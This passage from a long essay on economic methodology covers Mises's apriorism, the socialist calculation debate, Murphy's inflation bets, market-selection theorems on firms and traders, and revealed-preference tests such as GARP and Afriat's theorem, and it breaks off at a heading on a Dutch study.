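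Scheall doubts that anyone can say what Mises's own justification was. Mises wrote that knowledge of action comes from reason, not experience, and is perfectly certain. He also wrote that the human mind evolved, that people are fallible, and that there is something to be said for a kind of pragmatism, but he did not explain how these views fit together. His student Israel Kirzner recalled Mises telling him that the axiom came from "experience". Friedrich Hayek, who knew Mises well, thought he exaggerated.

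Leeson and Boettke, in *Was Mises Right?*, defend a more moderate Mises. They quote his statement that an economist can never be sure of having avoided error and must keep re-examining his theories. They also separate pure theory from theory about particular institutions and from history, and argue that Mises wanted pure theory in order to help with history. Scheall replies that moderate readings ignore the passages in which Mises claimed certainty. An Austrian could accept all of Scheall's points about Mises and still defend the axiom on Rothbard's or Hoppe's grounds, because the validity of a proof does not depend on its discoverer's opinions.

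The comparison with geometry is harder to defend. Scheall notes that mathematicians worked out consistent alternatives to Euclid's geometry around 1830, and that Einstein's work later cast further doubt on Kant's claim that we know the geometry of space a priori. Pythagoras's theorem still follows from Euclid's axioms, but we have to measure to find out how well those axioms describe physical space. Mises knew Einstein's remark that mathematical theorems are not certain insofar as they refer to reality. He answered that human action is different because action and reason have the same source, so we understand action from the inside. This answer is reasonable for the concept of action but much less convincing for the added premises, because a farmer cannot learn by introspection how many horses it takes to pull his neighbor's plow.

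### The argument about socialist planning

Mises's most famous use of this kind of reasoning was a 1920 article about an economy in which the state owns all the machines, factories and raw materials. He argued that its planners would have no way to tell which production methods were wasteful.

Suppose a planner can build a bridge in two ways. One design takes 500 tons of steel and 40,000 hours of labor, and the other takes 300 tons and 60,000 hours. If steel costs 1,000 dollars a ton and labor 20 dollars an hour, the first design costs 1.3 million dollars and the second 1.5 million. If steel costs 3,000 dollars a ton, the first costs 2.3 million and the second 2.1 million. The better design depends on what other people could do with the steel. A market price reflects those other uses because the people who want the steel have to bid against the bridge builder. When the state owns all the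 steel, nobody bids for it, so it has no market price and the planner cannot combine the tons of steel and hours of labor into a total cost for each design.

Mises needed no statistics for this argument, and he made it before anyone had much experience of central planning. It also concerns something a purely technical description of an economy leaves out, since an engineer can say whether both bridges will stand but not which one would benefit the country more.

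The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that prices need not come from a market, though Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem. A planning board could announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as given. The managers would use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand production until marginal cost equaled the price. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up.

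Hayek answered that a board could not set and revise prices quickly enough for the huge number of goods in a modern economy, many of them made to order. He also doubted that managers could look up the cheapest method. Firms find it by trying to undercut one another, and the board would have no good way to check whether a manager had found it. Much of the relevant knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week.

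Hayek's argument is stronger, but it relies on facts about how quickly conditions change and who knows what. Hayek had come to think that the logic of choice cannot explain how people acquire knowledge, and he wrote that he could not follow Mises in treating economic theory as a priori. Lange had shown that the lack of a market for steel doesn't by itself rule out useful steel prices. To explain why Lange's scheme would work badly, Austrians needed premises that an economist has to check.

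The economist Bryan Caplan has made a related objection. Mises said that economic theory has no quantitative laws, so it cannot be used to work out how much harm the lack of market prices does. Yet Mises concluded that rational economic life under socialism was impossible, which sounds like a claim that the harm is very large. Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson replied that Mises meant only that socialism could not deliver the advanced production its supporters promised. This claim is clearer, but whether it is true still depends on how much waste an advanced economy can survive.

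### What the axiom leaves open

It is hard to think of any observable behavior that would contradict the action axiom. *Mises' Apriorism* (Share, 2012) explains that Mises counted idleness as action, because someone who does nothing has chosen not to interfere. Mises also held that all action is rational, since people always use means that they expect to work. Praxeologists do not classify reflexes as action, so reflexes do not contradict the axiom either. Hoppe wrote that we observe only bodily movements and have to understand them as actions.

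The rational-agent model is stricter than Mises's concept of action. It rules out circular preferences, such as those of the agent who pays 3 dollars to end up with the option it started with. Mises allowed such behavior, arguing that a person makes choices at different times, so a circle of choices may show only that the person changed their mind. Each of the three payments is an action, so praxeology gives no reason to expect a person to avoid them.

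Economists have brought a similar charge of emptiness against utility theory. Mises accepted that the theorems of praxeology are tautologies but denied that this makes them useless. He compared them to the Pythagorean theorem, which is already contained in the idea of a right triangle but took work to discover and teaches people something. The comparison is fair up to a point. A carpenter who measures two sides of a right triangle can calculate the third. Someone who wants to forecast behavior also has to put facts into the theory, and praxeology doesn't help find them.

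Mises limited his science to human action and claimed no knowledge of "subhuman or superhuman" action. Anyone applying it to a machine would first have to show that the machine acts in Mises's sense, and on Hoppe's view, a record of the machine's behavior would not be enough.

Praxeology also cannot be used to predict how large an effect will be or when it will come. Mises imagined a statistician who finds that a 10 percent rise in the supply of potatoes in Atlantis was followed by an 8 percent fall in their price. He said this was a fact about one place at one time and could not be used to predict what would happen elsewhere, because people value potatoes differently and change their minds. He left forecasting particular events to what he called understanding, the judgment historians use about people's aims and circumstances.

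### Murphy's inflation bets

In December 2009 Robert Murphy, an economist of the Austrian school, bet on such a forecast. The US Federal Reserve had been creating money on a huge scale since the 2008 financial crisis, and Murphy had written that Americans would face double-digit inflation. Caplan (2009) challenged him to a bet. Murphy would win $100 if consumer prices rose by at least 10 percent over any twelve-month period before January 2016, and would pay $100 if they did not. The economist David Henderson then made a similar $500 bet with him that ended in January 2013.

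Murphy (2011), in *Update on My Inflation Bets*, wrote that he would make the bet with Caplan again, but that the one with Henderson might turn into a "nailbiter". He blamed the crisis in Europe, which was leading people to hold dollars. By Murphy's own account, annual inflation peaked at almost 4 percent before Henderson's deadline, far below what he needed to win. Caplan (2016), in *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy*, reported that prices had risen by 9.5 percent between January 2010 and November 2015, less than Murphy needed in a single year. Caplan had relied on the prices of inflation-protected government bonds, which implied that investors expected low inflation.

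Murphy explained his mistake in a magazine symposium, *Whatever Happened to Inflation?* (Doherty, Schiff and colleagues, 2014). When the Federal Reserve buys assets, it adds to banks' reserves. If the banks then lend, a billion dollars of new reserves might lead to another nine billion in bank deposits. Murphy had expected investors to anticipate this within a year or two and get rid of their dollars. But people kept expecting low inflation, and the banks left their spare reserves at the Federal Reserve, which paid them 0.25 percent interest.

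All of this is consistent with the law about money that Austrians deduce from the axiom. As Hoppe stated it, money loses purchasing power whenever its quantity rises and demand for holding it stays the same. In this case demand had risen too. Steve Horwitz, another Austrian economist, made this point in a comment on *Murphy Inflation Smackdown* (Murphy, 2012). He wrote that he and Murphy might share a basic model, but that anyone who expected banks to want ever more reserves would have taken Henderson's side.

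The lost bets are therefore evidence about Murphy's judgment of banks and investors, not about the law. But this also means the law gave him no reason to choose one side of the bet over the other. If inflation had reached 12 percent, Austrians could not have counted it as support for the law either. The certainty that Hoppe claims for the law did not extend to the forecast, although a reader of Murphy's warnings in 2009 could easily have thought it did.

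Murphy admitted that he had "screwed up", but complained of a double standard. Two Keynesian economists, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, had badly underestimated unemployment after the 2009 government stimulus. Murphy (2013) quoted Paul Krugman, another Keynesian, who defended them by saying that their forecast reflected guesses about private spending and had little to do with Keynesian theory. Murphy asked why an Austrian could not likewise say that the Federal Reserve had raised prices, but from a lower starting point than he expected. Brad DeLong, one of Murphy's harshest critics, agreed with that account and estimated that prices would have been about 10 percent lower if the Federal Reserve had not expanded its holdings.

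Murphy was right that both sides used the same excuse. How good the excuse is depends on whether anyone can check it. A Keynesian who blames private spending can compare forecast spending with actual spending, and can also test the theory in other recessions. An Austrian can likewise compare forecast bank reserves with actual reserves, which may improve the next forecast. But if Mises was right about history, no number of such comparisons could count against Austrian theory.

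In 2014 Murphy still expected high inflation, though he said he could not tell when it would come. In 2022 the annual rate reached 8.5 percent, the highest since 1981. Murphy responded in *Keynesians and Market Monetarists Didn't See Inflation Coming*, where he called the bets his "worst professional mistake" and correctly pointed out that Krugman and other critics of the Austrians had missed the new inflation. But a warning without a date will come true if prices ever rise quickly, and inflation peaked that year at about 9 percent, which was still too low for him to have won either bet.

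## The argument that competition selects rational-looking agents

Friedman argued that competition ruins firms that don't maximize profit, so the survivors should maximize it even if their managers never calculate anything. Economists call this process market selection, because it shifts wealth or market share from some agents to others. If the argument holds, a forecaster can use the rational-agent model without knowing how the agents think. But early defenders of the argument disagreed about how much competition achieves, and economists who later worked out the mathematics found that competition often favors agents for reasons other than rationality.

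### Alchian's lucky survivors

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian doubted that a manager who can't foresee the future could try to maximize profit. Suppose one product will earn between $1 million and $2 million, while another may lose $1 million or earn $5 million. Alchian thought it was nonsense to ask which maximizes profit, since each offers a range of possible profits and the manager can only pick the range she prefers. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation.

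Alchian argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether or not it makes the largest profit it could. It needs only to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be once the other cars run out of fuel. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic will shift too, even though no driver has changed course.

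He used the same reasoning to respond to Lester's questionnaire evidence. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that already used less labor now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm in the industry ends up using less labor even if no single firm changes.

Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years.

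Alchian didn't believe that real businessmen act at random. He thought they copy successful firms, and he explained conventional markups as rules that grew out of this imitation. He thought they also learn by trial and error, though this can stop short of the best result. He compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last step was an improvement.

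### Friedman's stronger claim

Friedman acknowledged Alchian's paper but drew a stronger conclusion. He allowed that habit or chance might determine what a firm does. A firm prospers and can expand if its behavior happens to match that of a well-informed maximizer; otherwise it loses resources and needs outside money to stay in business. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as maximizers because the assumption sums up what it takes to survive.

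Suppose three companies make the same chair for 50, 45 and 40 dollars, and the best available method would cost 30. Alchian's argument implies only that competition may leave the 40-dollar company as the sole survivor, while Friedman's model puts the survivor's cost at 30. This gap also affects forecasts, because a company that could save 10 dollars a chair may respond to higher wages by finding some of those savings, as Lester's firms said they did, instead of cutting output. Alchian recognized this problem and wrote that confidence in such forecasts depends on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand.

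The economist Tjalling Koopmans replied to the selection argument in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). Selection leads to maximization only in certain circumstances, which economists can identify by modeling the selection process.

Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, set out to identify when competition favors profit-maximizing firms. His critique is less well known than Friedman's essay, as Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution*. For competition to have this effect, firms must keep their routines. A bakery that happens to set the best price this year will grow, but its growth won't spread good pricing if it sets next year's price in some other way. Profitable firms must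 also expand, but some owners would rather spend the money or stay small. Conditions must remain stable for long enough, because the routine that earns most when flour is cheap may lose money when flour is expensive. Finally, some firms must already be maximizing profit, since competition can only spread behavior that somebody has tried.

### Whether maximizing firms win

Lawrence Blume and David Easley built the kind of model that Koopmans had asked for. In their main version, firms cannot borrow, so they grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If two firms have equally patient owners, and one maximizes profit and consistently earns a higher return, the other shrinks to nothing. This supports Friedman's claim about which firms survive. But as some firms grow, their output changes prices, and a different technology may become the most profitable. When prices are sensitive enough to output,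 the industry can cycle forever and waste resources, even though every surviving firm maximizes profit. In that case, an economist who assumed the usual textbook equilibrium would mispredict the industry's long-run behavior.

Outside investors can weaken selection further. In some of Blume and Easley's examples, investors with mistaken expectations keep funding badly run firms and grow richer instead of poorer.

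*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008), a survey of this research, also describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. Dutta and Radner studied firms that have uncertain earnings and maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay, counting later dividends for less. Such a firm is almost certain to fail eventually, because it pays out cash that another firm would keep in reserve, and a run of losses uses up the rest. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximize the expected value of their dividends. The owners of the failed firms still acted rationally, because they preferred dividends to a company that would outlive them.

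Luck can also outweigh skill. *Special Issue Introduction* (2017), an overview of evolutionary research on business strategy, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next. If extreme luck is common enough, the firms that perform best in the long run owe more to luck than to skill, and competition can put the most skilled firms at a disadvantage.

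### Selection among traders

Financial markets seem to suit the argument better than industries do, because wealth changes hands so often. In 1964 the economist Paul Cootner argued that traders who forecast better than others would grow richer and that their growing wealth would move prices toward the true value, though nobody proved this at the time.

Blume and Easley illustrate the process with an economy that we can simplify to bets on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Before each toss, traders can buy claims that pay a dollar on heads and claims that pay a dollar on tails. One trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 60 percent, and the other believes it is 50 percent. They start with equal wealth, are equally patient, and get utility equal to the logarithm of what they consume. Such traders consume a fixed fraction of their wealth each period and divide the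 rest between the two claims in proportion to how likely they think each is to pay.

If we ignore interest, the price of a claim on heads is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader's share of total wealth rises from 50 to 54.5 percent. If it lands tails, the share falls to 44.4 percent. Whatever the current price, heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ten tosses typically include six heads and four tails:

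1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.223

The accurate trader therefore gains about 22 percent on the other in ten tosses. The natural logarithm of 1.223 is 0.201, which is 0.0201 per toss. We can also calculate this rate directly:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201

This quantity is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, a measure of how far they are from the truth. It is zero when the beliefs are exactly right. Over time the accurate trader's share approaches 100 percent and the price approaches 60 cents.

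Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, point out that the traders' shares of wealth change by the same formula a statistician would use to update probabilities. A statistician who first gave each trader an even chance of being right would give the accurate trader a 54.5 percent chance after one head. The price always equals the statistician's forecast for the next toss. In the long run, the price can be no better than the beliefs of the best-informed trader. If nobody believes the chance of heads is 60 percent and the closest belief is 55 percent, the price will settle at 55 cents.

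### Patience against accuracy

The traders in the example differed only in their beliefs, but Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a result that also covers differences in patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives to utility one period from now compared with utility today. Someone with an annual discount factor of 0.96 counts next year's utility at 96 percent of its value.

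The theorem assumes complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on any event, and total wealth that stays within fixed limits. For a series of independent events such as coin tosses, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs

A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which means his consumption shrinks toward zero. The index does not depend on attitudes to risk. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni had similarly concluded that, in an economy where some traders have correct expectations, only traders with correct expectations survive, once we allow for differences in patience.

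Now suppose that the accurate trader in the coin example has a discount factor of 0.96 and the mistaken one has 0.99:

| Trader | ln(discount factor) | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (believes 60 percent) | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| Mistaken (believes 50 percent) | −0.0101 | 0.0201 | −0.0302 |

The mistaken trader has the higher index, so the accurate trader vanishes and the price of a claim on heads settles at 50 cents. The accurate trader wins more from the bets, but with logarithmic utility she spends 4 percent of her wealth each period while the mistaken trader spends 1 percent, and that difference outweighs her better forecasts. The mistaken trader would outlast her even with a discount factor of 0.98.

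Economists don't regard impatience as a mistake, because the rational-agent model doesn't specify what people should want. The accurate trader here is fully rational, and she loses everything by acting on her preferences. A forecaster who expected the best-informed trader to dominate the market would be wrong about both which trader survives and the price.

When traders have equal indices, it can happen that none of them wins for good. Suppose two traders are equally patient, and one believes the chance of heads is 50 percent while the other believes it is about 69.5 percent. Their beliefs are equally far from the truth by relative entropy, so each trader will at times hold nearly all the wealth, and the price will keep swinging between the two beliefs.

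### Noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on signals that contain no useful information. In 1990 the economists Brad DeLong, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that in one model noise traders could move prices and earn higher expected returns than rational traders by taking more risk. The model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it couldn't show whether they would survive. In a second paper, the four economists argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, but they assumed that these traders' actions did not affect prices.

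Blume and Easley object that a high expected return doesn't ensure survival. Suppose our coin, with its 60 percent chance of heads, now returns twice the stake on a correct bet. A trader who puts everything on heads expects to gain 20 percent per toss. One who puts 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails expects to gain only 4 percent. But the first trader loses everything at the first tails and has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting ten tosses. The second typically gains about 2 percent per toss and never goes broke.

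DeLong and his co-authors answered that most noise traders would do badly, but a lucky few would grow rich so quickly that the group's share of wealth would rise. This would be true of an infinite crowd of gamblers who each toss a separate coin and stake everything on heads. Some would still have money after any number of tosses, and the group's average wealth would grow by 20 percent per toss. In a crowd of 1,000, however, the expected number of gamblers with money left falls below one after 14 tosses, and in a crowd of a million, after 28. Blume and Easley prove that the combined wealth share of any finite group of noise traders eventually approaches zero, even when they gamble less recklessly.

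They are right about a fixed group of traders who can only lose money to one another. In DeLong's first model, however, new noise traders keep arriving, so noise traders can still affect prices even if each generation fails.

### When nobody can bet against a mistake

The theorem can fail in incomplete markets, in which traders can't buy claims on some events. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who buy the same asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, but the other believes it triples their money. The traders save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Both earn the same actual return on their savings, so the optimist's wealth grows 1.5 times as fast. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has about 16 percent of their combined wealth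 after four periods and 2.5 percent after nine.

The optimist would lose if the accurate trader could sell him a claim that pays only when the asset triples their money. He would pay a high price for it and never collect. No such claim exists in the example, so his mistake only leads him to put off consumption. Real markets often lack such claims too. For example, it is hard to bet against an overpriced house.

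### Growing economies and very large crowds

In 2006 Leonid Kogan and three co-authors studied an economy in which total wealth can grow without limit. In such an economy, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a trader. Blume and Easley derive an index for this case by adding a term to the old one:

new index = old index + (1 − γ) × growth rate

The growth rate here is the logarithm of the factor by which the economy grows each period. γ is higher for people whose marginal utility falls faster as they consume more, and logarithmic utility has γ = 1. Suppose the economy grows by 3 percent a period and both coin traders have a discount factor of 0.96. If the accurate trader has γ = 2 and the mistaken one has γ = 1, the accurate trader's index is −0.0704 and the mistaken trader's is −0.0610, so the mistaken trader wins again. The accurate trader expects to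 be richer later, when extra consumption will add little to her utility, so she spends more now. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen if the future were certain, even though economists usually call γ a measure of risk aversion.

The draft paper *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari 2014) examines a market with infinitely many traders. One group consists of skilled traders who learn from past events by the rules of probability. Each trader in the other group has a fixed belief, and together they hold every possible belief. If γ is below 1, the skilled group vanishes. Most of the unskilled traders think prices are wrong, so they save more to profit from this, and a few happen to hold beliefs that match what occurs. Prices still end up accurate, because the traders who come to dominate are those whose beliefs happened to be right.

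Blume and Easley's objection to infinite crowds applies here too. Massari replies that a very large crowd is a good approximation when there hasn't been enough time to tell similar strategies apart. In that case the rational-agent model could predict prices correctly while being wrong about the people who set them.

### Selection among rules of thumb

All the traders in these theorems maximize expected utility, so the theorems compare maximizers with one another and don't show that maximizers beat everyone else. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because Blume and Easley show that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones is consistent with some beliefs that a maximizer could hold.

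Blume and Easley addressed that question in 1992 by describing traders only by their rules for saving and betting. The trader whose wealth share has the highest expected growth rate wins. One winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings according to the true probabilities, which gamblers know as the Kelly rule. A patient, well-informed agent with logarithmic utility would follow it, but other rational agents would not. With our coin and equal prices for the two claims, an accurate trader with γ = 2 would put only 55 percent of her savings on heads. If someone else saves the same fraction and splits it 60 to 40 out of habit, he will gradually take over the market. Competition can therefore favor a trader with no consistent preferences over one who maximizes utility.

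Scott Condie obtained a result more favorable to the standard model in 2008. He studied traders who dislike unknown odds so much that they violate Savage's axioms, and put them in complete markets with expected-utility maximizers who had correct beliefs. When the economy as a whole was risky, the traders who disliked unknown odds vanished if the true probabilities lay well inside the range they considered possible. When the economy as a whole wasn't risky, they could survive but did not affect prices in the long run.

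### How long selection takes

The coin example also shows how slowly selection removes small errors. The table shows how long a mistaken trader would take to go from half of the wealth to 1 percent at the average rate of loss, if both traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, and the rival is accurate.

| Believed chance of heads (true chance 60 percent) | Rate of loss per toss | Tosses needed |
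|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.0201 | 228 |
| 55 percent | 0.0051 | about 900 |
| 59 percent | 0.0002 | about 22,000 |

Halving the error makes selection about four times slower. Selection nearly eliminates the trader who believes 50 percent within a year if each toss stands for a trading day, but takes more than two centuries if each toss stands for a year. Luck adds to the delay, since after 100 tosses he still has about an 18 percent chance of being ahead.

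When traders learn, their wealth can take even longer to diverge. Suppose one trader knows that the tosses are independent and has to estimate only the chance of heads, while another allows for the possibility that each toss depends on the last. Both will learn the truth, but the second has more to estimate and so learns more slowly. Blume and Easley show that this alone makes such a trader vanish. With logarithmic utility and equal patience, the first trader's lead grows only roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, so doubling the lead takes about four times as many tosses.

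Firms usually enter and leave a market more slowly than trades occur. *Special Issue Introduction* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, based on evidence from real industries, in which competition among organizations took a very long time to approach a steady state. In many cases, a stronger strategy never replaced a weaker one that had become common enough early on.

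## Utility as a summary of choices, and whether it says anything

Friedman's as-if method and the selection argument both assume that economists can tell when behavior looks like maximization. Samuelson took the first step toward a test in a 1938 paper about what shoppers buy at different prices. He hoped to do without utility, but the economists who followed him worked out exactly which purchases fit a utility function. Critics object that anyone can make any purchases fit if they are free to redescribe them.

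### From Samuelson to Varian

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the observer concludes that she prefers the basket she bought. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who has revealed that she prefers x to y should not reveal on another day that she prefers y to x.

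The weak axiom misses longer circles. Suppose a shopper spends 2 dollars a day on one piece of fruit:

| Day | Apple | Banana | Mango | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Apple |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Banana |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Mango |

A shopper buys an apple on Monday when a banana is cheaper, a banana on Tuesday when a mango is cheaper, and a mango on Wednesday when an apple is cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, but together they show that she prefers apples to bananas, bananas to mangoes, and mangoes to apples. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that forbids such circular preferences, however many goods they involve. He showed that no stricter test follows from utility maximization, so Samuelson's attempt to avoid utility had led back to it.

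Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an economist knows what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to test a finite list of purchases. In 1982 Hal Varian made the method practical by finding a fast way to check Afriat's condition, which he named the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP.

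### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Let xₜ be the basket that a shopper buys on occasion t, and pₜ the prices she faces. The expression pₜ·xₛ is what some other basket xₛ would have cost her at those prices. Basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more:

pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

If a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ, economists drop the word "directly" and call xₜ revealed preferred to xₛ. GARP is the following condition:

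if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ

GARP requires that if her choices show she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ, then xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ on the day she bought xₛ. It is slightly weaker than Houthakker's axiom because it lets her be indifferent between two baskets.

For example, suppose bread costs 1 dollar and milk 2 dollars, and a shopper buys one loaf and two cartons for 5 dollars. Later bread costs 2 dollars and milk 1 dollar, and she buys two loaves and one carton, again for 5 dollars. Each time, the other basket would have cost 4 dollars, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. If she had bought the two baskets in the opposite order, she would have spent 4 dollars each time while the other basket cost 5, and her choices would not have conflicted.

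Afriat's theorem is that four statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

- Some utility function fits the purchases, meaning that the shopper could never have afforded a basket with higher utility than the one she bought. The function must be one on which she can always gain from some small change to her basket.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions, Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).
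- A continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less utility.)

In the third statement, Uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar on that occasion. For the bread and milk, the inequalities are U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. So two purchases can rule out every utility function of the permitted kind.

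When the purchases pass the test, an economist can recover only a range of utility functions that fit them, but that range can still support predictions about what the agent will do next. The method doesn't require knowing how the agent works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies it to an adversary's radar, treating a drone's maneuvers as the prices and the radar's responses as the purchases. Researchers have run similar tests on language models.

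GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so one slip can fail a shopper who is otherwise consistent. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. It counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent:

e × pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which the purchases satisfy GARP. In the bread-and-milk case, the shopper spent 5 dollars when the other basket cost 4, so the index is 4/5, or 0.8. On this measure, she wasted 20 percent of her money by choosing inconsistently. Demuynck and Hjertstrand also describe an index based on the money pump. A trader could buy each basket when it costs 4 dollars and sell it to her when she pays 5, earning 2 of the 10 dollars she spends, which is also 20 percent.

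### The vacuity charge

The vacuity charge is the objection that utility maximization fits every possible behavior and so predicts nothing. Every record of behavior does fit some utility function if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, or suppose that preferences change between choices. The bread-and-milk shopper could have grown fonder of bread between her two trips. Or we could count milk on Monday and milk on Tuesday as different goods, so that her two choices don't contradict each other. We can construct a utility function for any agent by assigning 1 to whatever it did at each moment and 0 to everything else. Critics have raised the same objection to predictions about advanced AI.

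Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals or values. In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. She appears to prefer nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, but she is only being polite. The contradiction disappears if we treat "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options.

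The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that nobody could test the hypothesis that "all decision-makers maximize something". We can't confirm it because we can't examine every decision-maker. He thought we can't refute it either, because we would have to search through everything a person might be maximizing. Mongin (1986) remarked that the conclusion was not new.

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, found a flaw in Boland's logic. Their example is the claim that everyone raised outside a clinic breathed some pollutant in infancy that makes all who breathe it at that age completely bald by 25. This claim has the same form as Boland's hypothesis, but a single thirty-year-old with hair who was raised outside a clinic refutes it, and nobody has to check each pollutant. In the same way, the bread-and-milk purchases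 refute the claim that the buyer is maximizing some utility function, and nobody has to check each function.

Even so, Dasgupta and colleagues accepted Boland's conclusion for a different reason. They describe a diner who orders beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know about the weather sees him choose differently from the same menu. To test whether the diner maximizes anything, the observer has to list the options as the diner sees them, and any number of features the observer hasn't noticed might matter to the diner. If the diner fails the test, he may be inconsistent or the list may be wrong, and his choices alone can't show which. They admit that science in general has this problem, because every experiment also tests assumptions about the conditions in which it takes place.

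Boland later explained that he was objecting to a style of defense in which an economist replaces each refuted utility function with another. Whether that is a fault depends on what the new function predicts. If the weather explains the diner's orders, he should order stew on the next cold day, and if politeness explains the guest's behavior, she should take the last apple when she eats alone. But a function that treats every moment as a new outcome fits all past choices and cannot predict future ones.

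### How much a test can exclude

Once we fix what counts as a good and assume that preferences stay the same, the theory excludes some behavior in advance. Suppose we have seen only the shopper's first purchase, one loaf and two cartons when bread cost 1 dollar and milk 2. We want to predict how she will spend 5 dollars when bread costs 2 dollars and milk 1, and she can buy fractions of a unit. Her old basket would now cost only 4 dollars, so if she buys a different one, she reveals that she prefers it. To be consistent, she must choose a basket she could not have afforded at the old prices, which means buying less than 1⅔ loaves. She could afford up to 2½, so the theory excludes a third of her possible purchases, but it doesn't predict which of the rest she will choose.

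In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding such a test is. He simulated consumers who spend their whole budget at random and defined the test's power as the share of them who violate GARP. In the bread-and-milk case, a random shopper violates GARP only if she buys more than 1⅔ units of the more expensive good on both occasions. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the power is 11 percent and 89 percent of random shoppers pass.

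A high pass rate is therefore little support for the theory if random behavior would pass too. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford combined the two figures in 2011, using an idea from the economist Reinhard Selten:

predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power)

The score can range from −1 to 1 and is near zero if real shoppers pass about as often as shoppers who choose at random. If every real shopper passed the bread-and-milk test, the score would be only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. If 80 percent passed, it would be −0.09, because random shoppers would pass more often.

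### A test on 1,182 Dutch adults

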